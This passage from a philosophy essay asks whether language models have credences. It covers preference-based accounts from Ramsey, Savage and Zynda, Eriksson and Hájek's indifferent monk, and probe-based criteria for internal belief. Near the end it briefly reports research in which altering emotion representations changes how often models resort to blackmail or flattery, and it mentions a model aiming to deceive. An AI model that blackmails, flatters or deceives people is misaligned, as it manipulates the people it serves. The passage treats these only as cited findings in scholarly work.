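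Requiring credences to obey the laws of probability would exclude squaring. In the example of the smokers, squaring 0.4 and 0.1 gives 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085, but squaring the overall report of 0.25 gives 0.0625. The requirement would not remove the ambiguity that arises when utility depends on the state, because different credences can then fit the same decisions if the utilities change too. Here, for example, one could halve the odds of disease for every patient and double the disutility of a missed case.

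Stated payoffs would exclude this rewriting too, but only if the model adopts them exactly. Suppose a model is told that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm but treats it as eight times as bad. It will switch decisions at a credence of 0.11 instead of 0.2. Varying the stated ratio won't reveal this if the model always doubles it, so the reported probability is the only evidence of which credence is right. If a capable model reports a probability of about 0.2 when it switches, and the stated payoffs put the threshold at 0.2, the simplest explanation is that its credence is 0.2. The model could instead be distorting its reports and its decisions by matching amounts. That seems unlikely unless something in its training encouraged it, but its decisions alone can't rule it out.

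## Whether credences need preferences

A language model might have credences even if its preferences are too patchy or inconsistent to yield them. The argument from missing preferences rules this out only if its first premise is true, which is that an agent's preferences fix its credences or are the only evidence of them.

### The case for the premise

Ramsey thought a degree of belief is roughly how far someone is prepared to act on the belief. He rejected the idea that it is the strength of a feeling, because people have hardly any feelings about the beliefs they hold most firmly. If Ann's credence in rain rose from 0.3 to 0.7, she would pay more for a ticket that pays out if it rains and be more likely to take an umbrella. If the change made no difference to what she would do in any circumstances, it would be hard to say what had changed.

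Elliott uses the name "preference functionalism" for the view that having a credence is largely or entirely a matter of having certain preferences. He counts Ramsey, Savage and the philosopher Donald Davidson among its defenders. The strictest version, which *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* calls constructivism, treats a credence function as only a way of describing patterns in an agent's preferences. A looser version identifies credences by the preferences they typically produce, which allows credences to be real causes of those preferences.

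David Lewis's 1974 interpretationist account relies on more than preferences. An interpreter looks for the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of what someone does, but also assumes that the person believes roughly what their evidence supports. Herrmann and Levinstein note that Lewis would even attribute to the person the mistakes we would have made with the same evidence and training.

This extra assumption helps single out one credence. Ann's bets fitted a credence in rain of either 0.5 or 0.2, depending on how much she valued money when it rained. If she has just read a reliable forecast that gives an even chance of rain, an interpreter should choose 0.5. But then her preferences and evidence together fix her credence, so Lewis's account supports only a weaker version of the premise.

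Showing that preferences are a good way to measure credences would not be enough either. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* says that decision theorists have rarely separated the problem of measuring degrees of belief from the problem of justifying claims about rational belief. Whether credences consist in preferences is a further question, because credences might exist without the preferences used to measure them, just as a room without a thermometer still has a temperature.

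### Zynda's alternative degrees of belief

Even perfect preferences fix an agent's credences only if we assume a rule by which the agent combines credences with utilities. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, illustrates this with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. Start with an agent who maximises expected utility with a probability function $p$, and define

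$$b(E) = 9p(E) + 1$$

An impossible event now gets 1 and a certain one gets 10. Ann's credence of 0.3 in rain becomes 3.7, and her credence of 0.7 in dry weather becomes 7.3. These add up to 11, but it is certain that one or the other will happen, which gets 10, so $b$ isn't additive.

Zynda pairs $b$ with a different rule of choice. For each event, multiply the degree of belief by the utility of the outcome, then subtract that utility once. Writing $u(f_E)$ for the utility of what act $f$ yields if $E$ occurs, the value of $f$ is

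$$\sum_E \big(b(E)\,u(f_E) - u(f_E)\big)$$

For Ann's 10-dollar rain ticket, this gives (3.7 × 10 − 10) + (7.3 × 0 − 0) = 27.

| Option | Expected utility with $p$ | Value with $b$ and Zynda's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 dollars for certain | 2 | 18 |
| Rain ticket | 3 | 27 |
| 4 dollars for certain | 4 | 36 |

Each value in the second column is nine times the corresponding value in the first, so both descriptions predict the same choices. We can't tell from Ann's preferences whether she has probabilistic credences and maximises expected utility, or has Zynda's degrees of belief and follows his rule.

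Zynda suggests that only what all such representations have in common is real. On the usual reading, this leaves only an ordering of propositions by confidence. Ann can think dry weather more likely than rain, but she can't think it much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, object that the sizes of differences in confidence explain too much to give up. Anyone would decide at once whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush's being an alien, but would need longer to choose between Bush's being an alien and Dick Cheney's. The difference in confidence is large in the first choice and small in the second, and an ordering alone can't represent that.

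The best reply to Zynda is that his numbers describe the same credences in another format. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* compares them to unusual scales of length. A 2-metre rod joined to a 3-metre rod makes a 5-metre rod. If we record a length of $m$ metres as $10^m$, the two rods get 100 and 1,000, and the joined rod gets their product, 100,000. The rods are the same, and we can still work out how much longer one is than the other. Physical laws involving length have to be rewritten for the new scale, just as Zynda's degrees of belief require a new rule of choice.

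This reply doesn't cover every alternative. Suppose Ann's credence is only 0.09 in rain and 0.49 in dry weather, but her attitude to risk leads her to weight the better outcome of each bet by the square root of its credence. She then values the rain ticket at 0.3 × 10 = 3, and all her other choices match those of someone with credences of 0.3 and 0.7 who maximises expected utility. On the standard interpretation, thinking rain fairly unlikely and being neutral about risk is a different state of mind from thinking it very unlikely and being drawn to long shots.

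The difference is even clearer with state-dependent utility. Changing Ann's credences in rain and dry weather from 0.5 each to 0.8 and 0.2 makes two equally likely events unequally likely, so no change of scale could turn one description into the other.

A constructivist can reply that the descriptions can't disagree, because there are no facts about Ann's credences beyond her preferences. This saves the premise, but it means that a credence of 0.5 in rain and a credence of 0.8 describe the same facts about Ann, so the question of how likely she thinks rain is has no single answer. Anyone who thinks the descriptions do disagree has to accept that something besides preference makes one of them correct.

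### Real people and the axioms

Savage's theorem applies only to agents who satisfy its axioms, and Meacham and Weisberg argue that people don't. Many people would cross town to save 10 dollars on a 50-dollar grocery bill, but not on a 2,295-dollar computer. In experiments, people violate the sure-thing principle in choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised. They also often choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the bet they rejected, which suggests that their preferences aren't transitive.

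Even someone who satisfied every axiom might not have the credences that the theorem assigns. Suppose Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility, and then acquires Moriarty's credences and utilities but keeps his own preferences. He no longer maximises expected utility, but the theorem still assigns him his old credences, because the assignment depends only on his preferences.

A defender of the theorems might say that people satisfy the axioms approximately, as real gases approximately obey the ideal gas law. Meacham and Weisberg reply that rival theories at the same level of abstraction fit people's choices better, such as prospect theory, which allows for the extra weight people give to small probabilities. But this is a stronger objection to expected utility theory than to deriving credences from preferences, since we could try to derive them with prospect theory's rule instead. It would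 then be hard to separate belief from attitude to risk, because either could explain why someone gives extra weight to the possibility of rain.

Another defence is only that the theorem would describe people correctly if they satisfied the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg reply that nobody has evidence about such people, who might form their preferences quite differently. A defender could also define credences as whatever numbers the theorem produces. That makes the premise true by definition, but most people have no credences in this sense, so it is unclear why it would matter that language models have none either.

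### A monk who is indifferent to everything

In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagine a Zen monk who has credences but no preferences. He looks across a valley and believes that Mount Everest is on the other side, but he won't bet on it, because he is indifferent between all things. If such a monk is conceivable, having credences can't be the same as having preferences.

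The monk's preferences are complete and transitive, but he is indifferent between all options. Of Savage's seven axioms, he violates only P5, which requires the agent to prefer some outcome to another. Every credence function fits his preferences, so we can't infer anything about what he believes from them.

One reply is to derive the monk's beliefs from what he would prefer if he had desires. For example, if he wanted to climb Everest, he would cross the valley. But acquiring desires might also change his beliefs about the mountain. We could stipulate that his beliefs stay the same, but then we would be relying on the beliefs we were trying to derive.

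A better reply uses the looser version of preference functionalism. The monk is in a state that typically leads people to bet on Everest, so he counts as believing that it is there, even though the state has no such effect on him. This saves the connection between credence and preference for people in general, but it doesn't save the premise, because the monk's own preferences no longer fix his credences.

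If the monk is possible, we can't infer that a language model has no credences merely because it has no preferences. But the example can't show that a model does have credences, because Eriksson and Hájek stipulate that the monk has beliefs, and whether language models have beliefs is the point in dispute. The monk also has a human brain and presumably had ordinary desires before he gave them up. We have no comparable population of language models in which we know that a certain internal state typically produces preferences.

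Most of the models in the experiments don't resemble the monk. They choose elephants over cockroaches and safer investments over riskier ones, but some of their choices conflict. No credence function fits an ordering that contains a cycle, whereas every credence function fits the monk's preferences. The closest parallel to the monk is Zhou and Ackerman's finding that models worked no harder for prizes they had ranked highly. But even a model without desires would answer questions and write programs, so it would have more behaviour to explain than the monk does.

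### Parity with people

People's preferences are also incomplete and inconsistent. If that showed that a language model has no credences, it would also show that people have none. Most of us are more confident that people have degrees of belief than we are of any premise in the argument, so we should suspect that one of the premises is false or demands more coherence than having credences requires.

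Language models and people are often inconsistent in the same ways. Smolin and Wilder list three inconsistencies that other researchers have cited against attributing beliefs to language models, all of which also occur in people: the models' decisions change with the framing of a problem, their actions don't match their stated beliefs, and their probabilities don't obey the laws of probability.

One response is that people come closer to satisfying the axioms, but whether they do depends on the test. With reasoning enabled, Qwen3-4B treated stated probabilities more in line with expected utility theory than people usually do, and Buchanan and Foster's models ranked investments with almost no cycles. But some models' choices depend more heavily on which option comes first than people's usually do, and a prompt can't give a person new preferences by assigning them a role.

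These differences may make models' credences less precise than people's, or confine them to one persona. To conclude that models have no credences, we would need a threshold of coherence that people reach and models don't, and a reason for setting it there. It may be better to treat coherence as a matter of degree. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports little exact coherence in models' representations of factual claims, but uses the formal theory as a standard and measures how far the representations depart from it.

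A stronger response is that we have evidence of people's beliefs besides their preferences. Meacham and Weisberg point out that beliefs are connected with perception, memory and emotion as well as preference. Ann's credence in rain rises when she sees dark clouds, and she may start to worry about her picnic. Behaviour can also be a poor guide to belief, since someone who knows cockroaches are harmless may still leave the room to avoid one.

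But anyone who gives this response concedes that preferences aren't the only evidence of credences, so they can't use it to defend the premise. They can give up the premise and still argue that people have credences and language models don't, but then they have to consider any other evidence about the models.

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Atkinson (2025) tested models from five families that had only been pre-trained. Bayes' theorem determines how much a piece of evidence should raise or lower a credence, and larger and more capable models came closer to changing their probabilities as it requires. These models had not been fine-tuned to act as assistants, so they have an especially weak claim to preferences of their own. The result is therefore some evidence of belief-like states without preferences, although a model could also produce it by predicting how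 a sensible writer would revise an opinion.

One could also accept that people and models are in the same position and conclude that neither has precise credences. Meacham and Weisberg take the more modest view that degrees of belief are a notion inherited from everyday psychology, and think it will take serious empirical work to find out what they are. On either view, the argument from missing preferences counts no more against language models than against people. But this similarity doesn't show that models have credences, since a program that chose at random would also have inconsistent preferences.

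### Four criteria for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for beliefs inside the model, where researchers can read and alter every number in the network. They want to find a mechanism that marks a sentence as true or false, or assigns it a level of confidence, and that the network then uses to produce its output. They set four criteria for such a representation, which can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

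Accuracy requires that a probe reading the representation mostly find true beliefs on questions where the model ought to have them, since true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Accuracy alone is a weak test, because many other properties correlate with truth in a typical set of test sentences. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were more than 80 per cent accurate on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences.

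To be coherent, the representation must approximately obey the laws of logic or probability, give the same result for different wordings of a claim, and extend to compound sentences. We can test this without knowing which claims are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's credences that it is even and that it is odd should add up to 1. Properties other than truth could also pass this test. A representation of what most Westerners believe might be about as coherent as a representation of what is true.

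Uniformity requires the same representation and decoding method to work across subjects. If a probe trained on cities and numbers works in every other domain where we can check it, we have some reason to trust it on questions whose answers we don't know. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the pattern of activity corresponding to truth seemed to differ between affirmative and negative statements about cities, which is weak evidence against uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein adopt this criterion mainly for practical reasons, because a system could track the truth in a piecemeal way we would find hard to decode.

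The use requirement is that the representation affects the model's output in the way a belief should. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a prompt in which someone is going out in the rain, doesn't want to get wet, and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then alter its internal activity so that the sentence "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief. In a simpler test, Marks and Tegmark altered the representation of a statement and checked whether the model became worse at judging the statement's truth.

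### What the criterion of use keeps

The criterion of use keeps Ramsey's idea that a belief is something an agent acts on, but reverses his method. Ramsey started with preferences and calculated the credences that would explain them, while Herrmann and Levinstein start with a candidate for the belief and check what it does. Their method doesn't require the model to rank every possible act or to have preferences without cycles.

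They still need something like a goal. In the umbrella example, the prompt supplies one by stating that the person doesn't want to get wet. Without that goal, the altered belief wouldn't predict any particular recommendation. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge this difficulty. Having more true beliefs would help both a model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive, but the two would write very different text. A goal from the prompt may be enough for a single test, as it was in the experiments that compared models' reported probabilities with their decisions.

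A representation can strongly influence a model's behaviour without being a belief. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies the four criteria to models' representations of emotions and finds the strongest evidence for use, because altering these representations changes how often models resort to blackmail or flattery. But accuracy has no direct equivalent for emotions, because they aren't true or false.

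A belief differs from an aversion in that its effect depends on the goal. Suppose the person in the umbrella example wants to get wet. An unaltered model should advise against the umbrella, but a model that treated umbrellas as useless against rain would have no reason to. If the researchers had instead given the model an aversion to umbrellas, it would recommend them less whatever the person wanted. So we can tell a belief from an aversion by varying the goal, much as decision theorists vary the prizes in a bet.

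Switching a representation from true to false isn't enough to fix a degree of belief, because it doesn't show whether the representation's original strength stood for a credence of 0.7 or 0.6. We could look for a bet that is worthwhile only at credences above 0.65, but then we have to know how much the model values each outcome, which is the problem of stakes that state-dependent utility raised. We could instead adjust the probe until 70 per cent of the claims it scores at 0.7 are true. But if an overconfident model has a credence of 0.9 in claims that are true only 70 per cent of the time, the adjusted probe would score them at 0.7, which is not the model's credence.

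The laws of probability could fix the scale without any preferences, as they do in Joyce's proposal to add a ranking of propositions by confidence. But, as with Savage's ranking of events, a few comparisons would be consistent with a wide range of credences. The model would therefore need a rich ordering by confidence instead of a rich preference ordering.
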